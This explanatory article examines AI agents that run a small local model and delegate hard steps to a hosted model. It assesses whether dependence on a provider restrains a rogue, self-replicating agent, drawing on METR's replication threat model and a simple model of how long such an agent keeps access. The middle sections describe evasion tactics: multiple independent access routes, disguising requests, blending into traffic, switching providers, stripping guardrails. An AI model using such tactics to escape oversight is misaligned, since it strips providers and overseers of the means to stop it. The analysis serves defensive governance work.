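# Weak local agents that delegate hard reasoning to stronger remote models

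## How a small local model and a stronger remote one share the work

In a split design, an AI agent uses two language models of unequal strength. The smaller one runs on the user's device and does the routine work. When a step looks too hard, the agent sends it over the internet to a much stronger model on a company's servers and continues with the answer. Researchers have published designs of this kind for phones, which have limited memory. The arrangement also matters for AI safety. A rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, could run on household computers and use a model far more capable than any those computers could run. But it would depend on a company that can record its requests, notice abuse and cut it off.

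### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough memory can run the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma family or Alibaba's Qwen, publish this file. The developers of most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

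The model is only one part of an agent. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, supplies the memory and the loop. It calls the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request (a web search, a command, an edit to a file), the harness runs the tool, puts the result into the next prompt and calls the model again. Memory files hold what the agent must remember from one day to the next, and the harness copies the parts each step needs into the prompt.

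A good harness can make up for some weakness in the model. The United Nations University argues that a modest model can work more dependably if its harness stores memory outside the model, restricts destructive actions and keeps a record of events. On that view, an agent's capability depends on both the model and the harness.

A harness can call a model on the same machine or use hosted inference, where the company that runs the model (the provider) receives the prompt on its servers and returns only the answer. Each hosted call includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The provider can log what each account asks and when. It can also revoke the account or the key, after which calls fail. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the harness has to supply any background a question needs, so a single request can contain much of the agent's recent history.

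### Three places to put the thinking

The simplest arrangement keeps everything on the device. For *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran three sizes of Gemma 4 on a laptop with no internet connection, API key or per-word charge. No provider sees what such an agent does or can stop it. But models small enough to run locally are less capable. Inkling 2 Mini, a new open-weight model that fits on a MacBook, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026), while GPT-6 Luna, a cheap hosted model, scores 28.

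At the other extreme, only the harness runs locally, and a hosted model does all the reasoning. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes an open-source personal agent, OpenClaw, that can run this way, with its memory and its connections to email and calendar on the user's machine. The device needs very little RAM, and the agent is as capable as the best model its account can access. But the provider receives the information behind every decision. If the account loses access to the model, the harness still runs, but the agent can't reason until someone connects it to another one.

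The split design uses a local model for routine steps and calls a stronger remote model only for the hard ones. If the remote calls stop, the agent becomes less capable but can still do the work its local model can handle.

Much depends on escalation, the local agent's decision to send a step to the remote model. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), an overview of such systems, describes this decision as a bet because the device must make it before the request's difficulty is known. One way to improve the decision is to train a separate router. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to collect both models' answers to a large set of prompts, label each prompt by whether the local model was good enough, and train a classifier to predict that label for new prompts.

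This kind of router suits single questions better than long tasks. The difficulty of an agent's work varies from step to step, so *Hera* (2026), a paper on device-cloud agents, argues that choosing a model once per request is too coarse. Switching also takes more work as a session goes on, because more context has to move to the other model. *Large Language Models over Networks* warns that routing based only on the current turn will tend to stay with the starting model, even when the other would handle later turns better.

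The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a different approach for agents that operate a phone's screen. Its local model both does the work and monitors it. At each step it looks at the screen, picks an action and carries it out, and the system writes the result to a shared memory on the device. Every few steps the local model compares its progress with the user's instruction. If the work no longer follows the instruction, and no sensitive data is involved, the system calls the cloud model, which receives the history and a summary of the error and takes over. Both models can read the shared memory's format, so either can resume from any point.

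This arrangement depends on the weaker model detecting its own failures. Crashes and error messages are easy to catch, but a database query that runs without an error and returns the wrong rows is much harder to detect. As a result, the step that most needs the stronger model may never be sent to it.

### A day with a small website

Lasn's results make it plausible that a small local model could handle routine work and leave harder reasoning to a stronger remote one. Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest of the three models on Lasn's laptop, passed all 14 tool-calling checks and extracted nearly every field from a set of sentences. It did badly on regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text), getting 3 out of 6 right at best, and completed 3 to 5 of 6 short agent tasks, depending on its settings.

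| Step | Who does it | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Load the home page every hour and check that it answers | The harness, with a fixed script and no model | Nothing |
| Sort the night's messages from the contact form | Local model | Nothing |
| Move a rehearsal to Wednesday on the events page | Local model, with a file-editing tool | Nothing |
| Find out why the ticket form broke after a software update | Local model tries twice, then escalates | The error message, the form's code, a summary of both attempts, the API key |
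| Install the suggested repair and test it | Local model and harness | Nothing |
| Deal with a test that still fails | Remote model, in a second escalation | The earlier material again, plus the first answer, the new error and the key |
| Answer a member who asks about her payments | The volunteer, because a rule keeps personal data on the device | Nothing |
| Note the day's changes in a memory file | Local model | Nothing |

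"Nothing" in the last column means only that the model provider receives nothing. Page loads and edits still go over the internet to the company that hosts the website.

The local agent makes only two remote calls all day, but they reveal to the provider what software the site runs, what went wrong, when it happened and which account made the request. If all the reasoning had been done remotely, the provider would also have received the visitors' messages and perhaps the payment question. A fully local agent would have sent the provider nothing, but it might have left the ticket form broken or installed a repair that looked right but wasn't.

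Real agents may send far more of their work to the remote model than this one does. In tests of *OpenPhone* (2025), another published design that splits work between a local model and a cloud model, the cloud model still performed about 65% of the steps.

### What household machines can hold

Memory limits the size of the local model. Weights consist of parameters, each parameter takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

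memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release model weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, often 4 for home use. Rounding a finished model can hurt its quality. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes simulating the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
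|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The bottom row corresponds to Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

These figures cover only the weights, and a running model needs more memory. For Gemma 4 at 4 bits, Google lists 6.7 GB for the 12-billion-parameter version and 17.5 GB for the 31-billion one, compared with 6 and 15.5 GB from the formula, because Google adds an allowance for overhead. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the amount of text it has in view. UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 16.2 GB to load a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, plus 1.4 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word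 or a piece of one) or 11.2 GB for one of 32,000. An agent that works for hours accumulates text quickly, so working memory can be a significant part of the total.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because all the weights still have to be loaded. Inkling 2 Mini, one such model, has 26.4 billion parameters. The Russian-language article *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) gives its size as about 20 GB, or roughly 6 bits per parameter, and lists a 32 GB Mac as the minimum hardware.

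Heavier compression can reduce the need for remote help by fitting a more capable model on a local device. In November 2026 the company PrismML released a version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 that takes up 5.9 GB, or under 2 bits per parameter. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it made 180 tool calls offline to trace a software bug, patch it and test the patch. The task was much the same as in the choir's ticket form example, but the model did it without remote help. A single demonstration is little evidence of how often this works.

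The best regular count of the hardware people have at home comes from Steam, a PC game store that surveys its users' machines every month. In the November 2026 results, which IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reproduces, 41% of machines had 16 GB of main memory and 37% had 32 GB. Models run much faster in a graphics card's own memory. The most common size of graphics memory was 8 GB, at 35%, followed by 12 GB at 21% and 16 GB at 17%. Only 2.3% had 24 GB.

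So an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on most of these computers. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs a 32 GB machine or a rare graphics card, unless it is compressed more harshly. A 122-billion-parameter model is too large for almost all of them. The survey probably overstates what ordinary households own, since people who play games buy stronger machines. It is also voluntary, and its results can swing from month to month. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) notes that the share of 32 GB machines rose by almost 5 percentage points in September and fell by slightly more in October.

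The memory available to a local model also depends on what else is running. Lasn's laptop had 36 GB, but by the end of the tests other programs had left only 6 to 11 GB free, and loading a 10 GB model into that space crashed some of the other jobs. An agent on a family computer would likewise compete for memory with the family's own programs.

Phones and routers have less memory. The average smartphone had 8.4 GB in December 2025, and premium models had about 11 GB, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). The operating system and open apps need part of that, but a small model still fits. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of its family and a size below the one Lasn tested, takes about 1 GB in Google's mobile format. For routers that run the free OpenWrt software, the project's *Supported devices* page lists a minimum of 64 MB and recommends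 128 MB. Even OpenWrt's own router has only 1 GB, according to its specification. A router might hold a simple harness, but not a model that can do useful work alone.

A top gaming card does much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one such card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models often look better on benchmarks than in use. Few households own such a card. By May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the closed frontier by only about four months on average on Epoch AI's capability index. But a model like Kimi K3 needs over a thousand gigabytes of memory, even at 4 bits per weight. Although the strongest open models are free to download, most households lack the memory to run them.

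### Why home devices come into it

Some household devices already do commercial work for outsiders as residential proxies, which route other people's internet traffic through a real home connection. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that AI companies' demand for web data is increasing demand for these proxies. Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (2026) describes how Bright Data, a proxy seller, puts its relay software into consumer apps, including smart TV apps, and markets a network of more than 400 million home addresses. App developers earn money while the software runs. Users have often agreed to something, but Gen Digital, a consumer security company, points out that a phrase like "share your unused bandwidth" does not tell them that strangers may route traffic through their home. Some ask whether these devices could also host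 AI agents. Relaying a web request takes almost no memory, but running a capable model takes gigabytes, so most relay devices could hold at best a harness or a very small model and would have to rely on a model elsewhere for hard reasoning.

Two questions remain about a rogue agent that splits its work between a local model and a remote one. The first is how much the remote model adds to what a household machine can do by itself. If it adds little, losing the provider would hardly slow the agent down. The second is how much relying on a remote model constrains the agent, which depends on whether a provider would notice the agent and cut off its access, and whether the agent could then switch to another provider.

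## Arguments about dependence on a hosted model

Writers on AI governance were arguing about hosted models before anyone had much evidence on rogue agents. A company can monitor the users of a model it hosts and cut off their access, but it can't do either to people using a copy it has handed over.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the hosted arrangement "structured access", meaning a controlled, arm's-length interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to keep the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. This is possible because a model's weights are both information and a tool. Users can send questions to a hosted model without getting the file of weights, which they could otherwise inspect, copy and pass on.

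Shevlane's example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, and other users couldn't use it at all. Withholding the code therefore didn't separate good uses from bad ones. A developer also can't take information back after sharing it, or stop the recipients from sharing it further.

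Hosting a model gives its developer more ways to control how it is used. The developer can vet customers, limit how many questions each one asks, forbid some uses, change the rules later, monitor what customers do and block those who break the rules. Shevlane calls these procedural controls, as opposed to controls built into the software. The difference matters a good deal for a rogue agent, because a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is a software control, and whoever holds the weights can train it away. Procedural controls work only while requests pass through the company's servers, but the user has no copy of them to tamper with.

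Shevlane had human customers in mind, but the mechanism also works on an agent with no human behind it, because the provider can close an account whoever or whatever is using it. However, closing an account does nothing to the agent itself, which may find another account.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that giving everyone a copy of the technology doesn't spread power in the sense that matters most, because users can do as they like with their own copies but have no say over what others do with theirs. The objection still applies to personal agents, since a company that can cut off a rogue agent can also cut off one that a household depends on.

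### METR's threat model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, approached the subject from the agent's side and asked what an agent would need in order to survive without anyone's permission. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things without help:

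- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

The definition does not require the agent to steal its own weights, so that the threshold would still be useful if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

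The four agents tested could not have met the third condition, because they were harnesses that called GPT-4 or Claude through a company's interface and had no weights to install. The definition described a self-contained agent, but these agents depended on a provider for all their reasoning. They completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, which is weak evidence about models three years newer.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, turned the idea into a sequence of steps. First, a capable model's weights leave its developer's control through theft or open release. Some copies then run as agents with no human in charge. They earn money, perhaps from scams, and spend it on hardware to run more copies. To survive shutdown attempts, they spread that hardware across many hidden sites, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. A large population of these agents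 could then cause serious harm.

METR looked for a decisive barrier that would make the sequence fail and found none. This is a weaker claim than predicting that the agents would succeed, because each step might still be difficult and they would have to manage all of them.

METR also said that it was not prioritising this threat model, although it still thought some of the capabilities involved were worth testing for because they could make other dangers worse. The harm an agent can do is limited while people can easily catch it and switch it off, and an agent that can replicate may escape that limit. The lower priority is easy to defend, because if weights this capable are circulating, human criminals have them too and can buy computers without impersonating anyone. Rogue agents would also have far less hardware than the companies developing AI, whose own models may already be doing sensitive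 work with much less need to hide. Views inside METR vary, however. Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling there, warned that many colleagues probably disagreed with his thoughts on which threats to focus on.

### What changes without the weights

Most of METR's sequence depends on its first step. An agent that holds its weights needs hardware to run them and money to pay for it, but an agent that calls someone else's model can skip much of this.

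*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes how such an agent could spread. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, the agent has to put those files on another machine, install the harness, which is free to download, and start it. The essay estimates that even with a longer history included, the text would total about 1 megabyte, compared with 1 terabyte for the weights of a large model. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text would upload in under a second, while the weights would take about nine days.

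A split design is slightly heavier, because it also needs a local model of a few gigabytes, but anyone can download one of those.

| | Agent that holds the weights of its best model | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs on each new machine | Up to about a terabyte of weights | Text files, a harness and a small open-weight model |
| What it needs for hard reasoning | Enough specialised chips to run the large model | An account that a provider has not closed |
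| Who sees its hard questions | Possibly nobody | The provider |
| How it gets a better large model | Trains its own further, or obtains another | Waits for the provider to offer one, or switches |
| What could weaken many copies at once | Finding and seizing hardware in many places | One provider's decision, if the copies share it and it can recognise them |

Some common claims about rogue replication apply only to the middle column. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that monitoring an AI system's API calls no longer works as a safeguard once the system can replicate reliably. That follows if the system runs its own weights and makes no such calls, but if it sends its hard decisions to a provider, monitoring those calls may be the best safeguard left.

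*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says rogue replication is at the edge of what the organisations deploying agents can govern, partly because no party has the authority to shut the agents down everywhere they run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) likewise warns that replicating agents have no single off switch. When a local agent delegates its hard reasoning to a hosted model, the model's provider comes closest to having one, because it can cut off access. But that stops only the hard reasoning, and the rest of the agent can keep looking for another provider.

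The split design makes the agent much easier to copy but, in one respect, much more fragile. Extra copies help far less against a provider that has learned to recognise the agent's requests than against someone cleaning up individual computers, and the added traffic may make those requests easier to spot.

### Real restraint, weak restraint or no restraint

Writers disagree about how much this fragility matters. The discussion below *Personality Self-Replicators* contains three different answers, and eggsyntax gives some support to each.

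**Dependence is a real restraint.** On this view, an agent doing difficult tasks over a long period has few models to choose from. eggsyntax wrote in a reply that open models were still too weak at long tasks, which gave the few companies with better ones a very powerful point of intervention. Another participant, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, pointed to the cost of long sessions with a frontier model. This user also doubted that anyone could succeed in deliberately building an agent to perpetuate itself by harmful means, because the user thought the hosted model was intelligent enough to do it but not inclined to. Such a refusal would restrain the agent before anyone at the company noticed it.

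Dependence on a hosted model strongly restrains an agent only if the agent needs the model for something essential. The provider must also be able to tell the agent's requests from everyone else's. This could be hard because providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, according to eggsyntax, who expects successful agents to blend in. The provider must then act before the agent gets what it needs. A single answer may be enough to repair a fault or choose a plan, and the agent keeps that answer even if the provider later revokes its account.

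**Dependence on a hosted model restrains agents only weakly, because they can replace lost access.** According to the essay, providers' precautions will probably work only partly, since the harness can use any company's model and an agent can disguise the purpose of its requests. The agent also keeps its memory when it changes provider. One commenter compared half-measures to an incomplete course of antibiotics: if providers remove most of the agents but not all, the survivors will be those best at getting around the controls, and they will have less competition. This argument applies only if the agents copy themselves with variations. eggsyntax agreed with it for that case but could also imagine only a handful of such agents, with little variation among them.

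This view assumes that the agent can get new access quickly, pay for it and do so repeatedly. Another commenter doubted this because almost every agent they had used failed an ordinary CAPTCHA, and opening accounts involves many such obstacles. That was a fair point about the agents of early 2026, though better models tend to overcome obstacles of this kind. The new account also has to lead to a different company, because the original one may recognise the agent again.

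**Attackers can avoid the restraint because open-weight models are capable enough.** An analysis in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it work out the rest, from finding possible weaknesses to collecting the data. The models used were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are no longer at the frontier. According to the analysis, the same attacker could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6 running locally, and users can easily remove an open-weight model's guardrails, which would also answer the argument that the model won't cooperate.

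Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that releasing a model's weights publicly is hard to undo, because weights are easy to copy and nobody has a reliable way to verify that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. If a dangerous model were public and small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible.

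The weak point in this view is that the strongest open models don't fit on household machines. An agent confined to those machines has to use a much smaller model, and a model that can do what Lawfare's analysis calls "workaday hacking" may not be able to outwit people who are trying to remove the agent. The agent could rent a server and run a large open-weight model there, but it would then depend on the hosting company, which could switch off the machine even if it didn't read the agent's prompts.

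The case for this view will probably strengthen over time. One commenter predicted in early 2026 that open models would match the then-current frontier models within six to nine months. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of about four months, which suggests that the prediction was, if anything, cautious. eggsyntax expects that once agents can run on open-weight models, those that do will usually be harder to shut down than those that call a provider. But open models that match an earlier frontier still trail the current one, and an agent trying to evade defenders who use current frontier models may need to keep up with them.

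Each of the three views can be right about a different agent. An agent that sends crude scam messages may never need a remote model, while one that has to find new security flaws may need the best model available.

### A simple model of interrupted access

The dispute between the first two views is largely about time: how long the agent keeps its access, and how long it takes to get it back. Suppose that access lasts T on average before the provider closes it and that replacing it takes R on average. One full cycle then lasts T + R, and the remote model is available for T of that, so in the long run:

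availability = T ÷ (T + R)

If T is 5 days and R is 1 day, the agent can use its stronger model 5 days out of 6, or 83% of the time. These inputs and all the others below are illustrative, not measured.

An agent might keep several routes open at once. It then loses remote reasoning only when all of them are closed. If closures are independent of one another, the chance that n routes are all closed is the chance for one, multiplied by itself n times:

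availability with n independent routes = 1 − (R ÷ (T + R))ⁿ

For three routes that gives 1 − (1/6)³, or 99.5%. Only if the routes are independent is this figure as discouraging for defenders as it looks. If the agent buys access from three resellers that all pass its requests to the same upstream provider, and that provider recognises the agent and blocks all three routes together, availability falls back to 83%.

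| Access lasts (T) | Replacement takes (R) | One route | Three independent routes | Three routes with one upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 day | 83% | 99.5% | 83% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 20% | 49% | 20% |

Cutting T to 6 hours makes a large difference, even against three independent routes. But only the ratio of T to R matters, so a provider that can't detect abuse faster could try to slow replacement instead. With T still at 5 days, one route would also fall to 20% if a new account took 20 days to obtain. To keep an agent with three independent routes below 50%, defenders have to close each route in roughly a quarter of the time it takes to replace.

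The formula for several routes assumes that the agent can replace all its closed routes at the same time. If it can replace only one at a time, and the times are exponentially distributed, an agent with three routes has access 97.5% of the time when each route lasts 5 days on average, but only 22% when each lasts 6 hours. With this limit, extra routes add almost nothing when access is revoked quickly.

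Availability is a poor guide to how much an interruption disrupts an agent's work. An agent that needs two answers a day can save its questions until access returns. With exponential times and one route, a question that comes up at a random moment waits 4 hours on average if T is 5 days, and 19 hours if T is 6 hours. The volunteer's website assistant could tolerate either wait, but an agent like OpenPhone, which left most of its steps to the cloud model, would be unable to continue for much of the day.

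The long-run average also holds only if the agent always finds a replacement eventually. It might run out of money or of companies willing to serve it. If each closure has a 10% chance of being permanent, the agent gets ten periods of access on average. That is 50 days of remote reasoning if each period lasts 5 days, or 2.5 days if each lasts 6 hours. This total may be more useful to defenders than the long-run average because it accounts for the agent losing access permanently, not just being interrupted.

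None of this touches the third view, which is about the size of the loss. A rough way to include it is to weight the two models by the time the agent spends with each:

average capability = availability × capability with the remote model + (1 − availability) × capability with the local model alone

If the two capabilities are nearly equal, even fast revocation changes little, but T and R matter a great deal when the gap is large.

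Evidence can replace most of these assumptions. Experiments that give the same tasks to small and large models can estimate the gap in capability. Records of account closures and stolen keys can help estimate T, while studies of the resale market can help estimate R and how many apparently separate routes lead to the same upstream provider. The figures for T need the most care, because providers' closure records include only the accounts they caught and so tend to make access look shorter than it is.

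## What a remote model adds to a household-size one

Researchers measure the gap between a local model and a remote one by giving the same tasks to the small model, the large model and the two working together, then counting how many each finishes. Most of this work is meant to cut cloud bills rather than to study rogue agents, but the same comparison is needed in the dispute over how much local agents depend on remote models.

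### Local, remote and combined scores

*OpenPhone* comes closest to a working agent. Its 3-billion-parameter local model operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing what to tap. The paper tests the system on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in ordinary Android apps, where it did best with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the remote model. Before each task, the system uses the local model's past results to estimate how soon to start checking on it and how often. Each check looks for repeated actions, a departure from the expected path or badly chosen actions. If the system finds any of these, the remote model takes over for the rest of the task.

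Because the agent can switch to the cloud model but not back, the cloud model does most of the work. Cloud calls fell by only about 10% compared with using the cloud model for everything, including the overhead of deciding when to switch. An agent built like this would save little money and would still show the provider most of what it did.

With single questions, researchers can set in advance how much is sent to the remote model. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* describes small models trained to decide for themselves when to ask DeepSeek-R1, the remote model, for help with maths problems. During training, a small model received the full reward for solving a problem itself, and a smaller reward if it asked for help and DeepSeek-R1 then got the answer right. When the researchers made the two rewards equal, the small model stopped reasoning and asked for help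 every time.

Rewards like these need retuning whenever the tasks change. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) describes a method that sets a budget for remote calls and lets the price of a call adjust itself. The local model writes a group of responses to each question, and training encourages or discourages each response according to its score:

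score = (reward − group's average reward) − λ × (cost − group's average cost)

The reward depends on whether the final answer was right. The penalty is λ if the response called the remote model and 0 if it didn't. After each batch of questions, λ rises if the local model has gone over its budget for remote calls and falls if it has stayed under.

In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) put the remote model in charge instead. Their tasks were questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. The remote model, GPT-4o, never reads the document. It writes a short program that cuts the text into pieces and attaches a simple question to each. An 8-billion-parameter local model answers those questions, drops the pieces where it found nothing and sends the rest back. GPT-4o then either writes the final answer or starts another round.

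| Tasks | Local alone | Together | Remote alone | What went out | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (*OpenPhone*) | 15.2% | 47.1% | 56.5% | About 65% of steps | 77% |
| Maths, average of five test sets (*Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs*) | 43.7% | 66.7% | 93.8% | 30% of questions | 46% |
| Maths, one test set (*Joint Continual Learning*) | 55.3% | 84.5% | 98.4% | 30% of questions | 68% |
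| Programming (*Joint Continual Learning*) | 44.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 50% of questions | 78% |
| Long documents (Narayan and colleagues) | 44.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 18% of the all-remote cost | 95% |

The maths and programming rows are for a local model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column is the gain from working together divided by the difference between the local and remote models.

Random choice gives a baseline for that column. A system that sends out 30% of its questions at random should close about 30% of the gap, and in both maths experiments the random version did almost exactly that. So much of the benefit comes from having a strong model to ask, and careful choice adds to it. With a 30% budget, the remote model can correct at most 30 answers in every hundred, so even perfect choice would have raised the model in the second row from 43.7% to about 74%.

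The document experiment closed nearly the whole gap and cut the cost of a question from 23 cents to 4. It did so by working around small models' trouble with multi-part instructions and long texts. Splitting a multi-part instruction into separate requests raised a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 56 points, while lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered its performance on a simple search for facts by 13%. For a rogue agent, this design would be cheap and would keep most of its files on the device. But the remote model plans every task, so if the agent lost its provider, the local model would be left with the multi-part instructions and long texts it handles worst.

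An agent might try to overcome this dependence by training its local model further, but the continual-learning experiment suggests that the model could lose some of what it learned earlier. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model was then trained on programming and general knowledge, its unaided maths score fell from 55.3% to 44.4%. In the opposite order, its programming score fell from 44.0% to 24.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model kept most of what it had learned, so the problem may be milder at sizes that fit on a desktop computer.

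### Larger local models need less help

Most of those local models are smaller than they need to be to run on a home computer. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on most machines in the Steam survey, and the benefit of remote help seems to shrink quickly as the local model grows.

Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested three sizes of local model on 52 short tasks in which a model must call the right software tool with the right details. The stronger remote model scored 92.3%. A local model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 67.3% alone and 82.7% when it sent out about 31% of its steps. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% alone and 90.4% when it sent out about half its steps, and choosing those steps at random did just as well. Each task counts for about 2 points, so the 3-billion-parameter model's gain is too small to be meaningful, but the smaller model's gain of about 15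 points is not. The remote model in this experiment had only 7 billion parameters at 4 bits. By the memory formula, its weights take 3.5 GB, so most home computers could run it locally.

Similarly, in the phone experiment, AutoGLM-Mobile, a 9-billion-parameter model specialised for phone control, finished 46.4% of the same AndroidLab tasks unaided, almost the same share as the 3-billion-parameter model finished with Gemini's help. The comparison isn't quite even, because AutoGLM-Mobile also received a text description of each screen's layout. Screenshots also take up working memory. In *OpenPhone*'s speed tests, a different 9-billion-parameter model could not hold enough context on one RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

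*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for a well-equipped household. It compares GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, with GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 15 GB and about 180 GB, so a 32 GB computer could hold the smaller model, but almost no household has a computer that could hold the larger one. Both models were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, each labelled with the time an experienced engineer would need to fix it.

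| Engineer's estimated time | Number of faults | 30-billion-parameter model | 355-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 45 | 2% | 36% |

The household-size model solves four-fifths as many of the quick repairs as the large one, but almost none of the long ones, where nearly all the capability comes from the large model. An average over all 500 faults would obscure this difference. A rogue agent whose provider cuts it off could lose a little of its capability or almost all of it, depending mainly on how hard its work is. Both models ran on data-centre chips, and a compressed copy of the household-size model on a home computer might do somewhat worse.

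In all these experiments the remote model was available whenever the system called it. The researchers had valid accounts or ran the "remote" model themselves, and the tasks (maths problems, medical records, phone settings and broken code) were harmless. The combined scores therefore don't reflect refusals, closed accounts or the effort of making a request look innocent. Any of these would lower the combined score but not the local one, so a rogue agent should expect a smaller benefit from the same pair of models than the researchers got. The experiments also can't show whether a provider would notice harmful work that an agent had divided among several models.

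### The escalation problem

A local model that doesn't recognise a hard step won't send it out, and such lapses add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, of which 10 are hard, and that one failed step ruins the whole. The local model succeeds on 99.5% of easy steps and 90% of hard ones. The remote model succeeds on 99% of hard steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of all 50 chances:

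| Who does the ten hard steps | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| Local model does all ten | 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.90¹⁰ = 29% |
| Remote model does all ten | 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ = 74% |
| Remote model does eight, and two go unrecognised | 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.99⁸ × 0.90² = 61% |
| Remote model does two, and eight go unrecognised | 0.995⁴⁰ × 0.99² × 0.90⁸ = 35% |

The last row is roughly the result for an agent that sends ten of its 50 steps to the remote model at random, since on average only two of those ten would be hard. The agent would make as many remote calls as one with perfect judgement but gain 6 points instead of 45.

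If a task has 40 easy steps and the local model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it completes all of them only 82% of the time. The other 18% of tasks would fail even if the remote model handled every hard step perfectly. Real agents do better than this because they can often retry a failed step, but they retry only when they notice the failure, and that also depends on the local model.

Judging difficulty from the request alone works poorly. *SWE-Router*, a paper on coding agents, explains that two bug descriptions can look similar even when one bug is a typo and the other requires redesigning several modules. The approach also worked poorly in the maths experiments, where the researchers trained a separate classifier to pick the problems for DeepSeek-R1. The classifier learned its training examples well but did badly on new ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60.8% with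 the classifier, against 58.2% with random choice.

Training the small model to decide when to delegate worked better, partly because it usually tried a problem before sending it out. On the largest test set, it wrote an average of about 185 words of working before delegating. It still got wrong about 28% of the problems it kept, and these made up nearly all of the combined system's errors. This was partly because the budget limited how many problems it could send out. When the researchers let it send out about half the problems, it got 90% of the rest right. An agent set up to limit cost or avoid detection would send out fewer problems, and would therefore keep more of the ones it can't solve.

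In a task with several steps, the agent can decide at each step whether to use the remote model. Younesi's system checks every action the local model proposes for signs of trouble, such as low confidence in the wording, details that don't fit the tool's format, or repeated attempts that disagree. On 100 tasks averaging four steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter local model finished 48% alone and 69% with 30% of its actions sent to the stronger model, which finished 82% alone. With the same share of remote actions, choosing one model for the whole task gave 57% and random choice gave 60%. The test was too small to establish that the checks work better than random choice.

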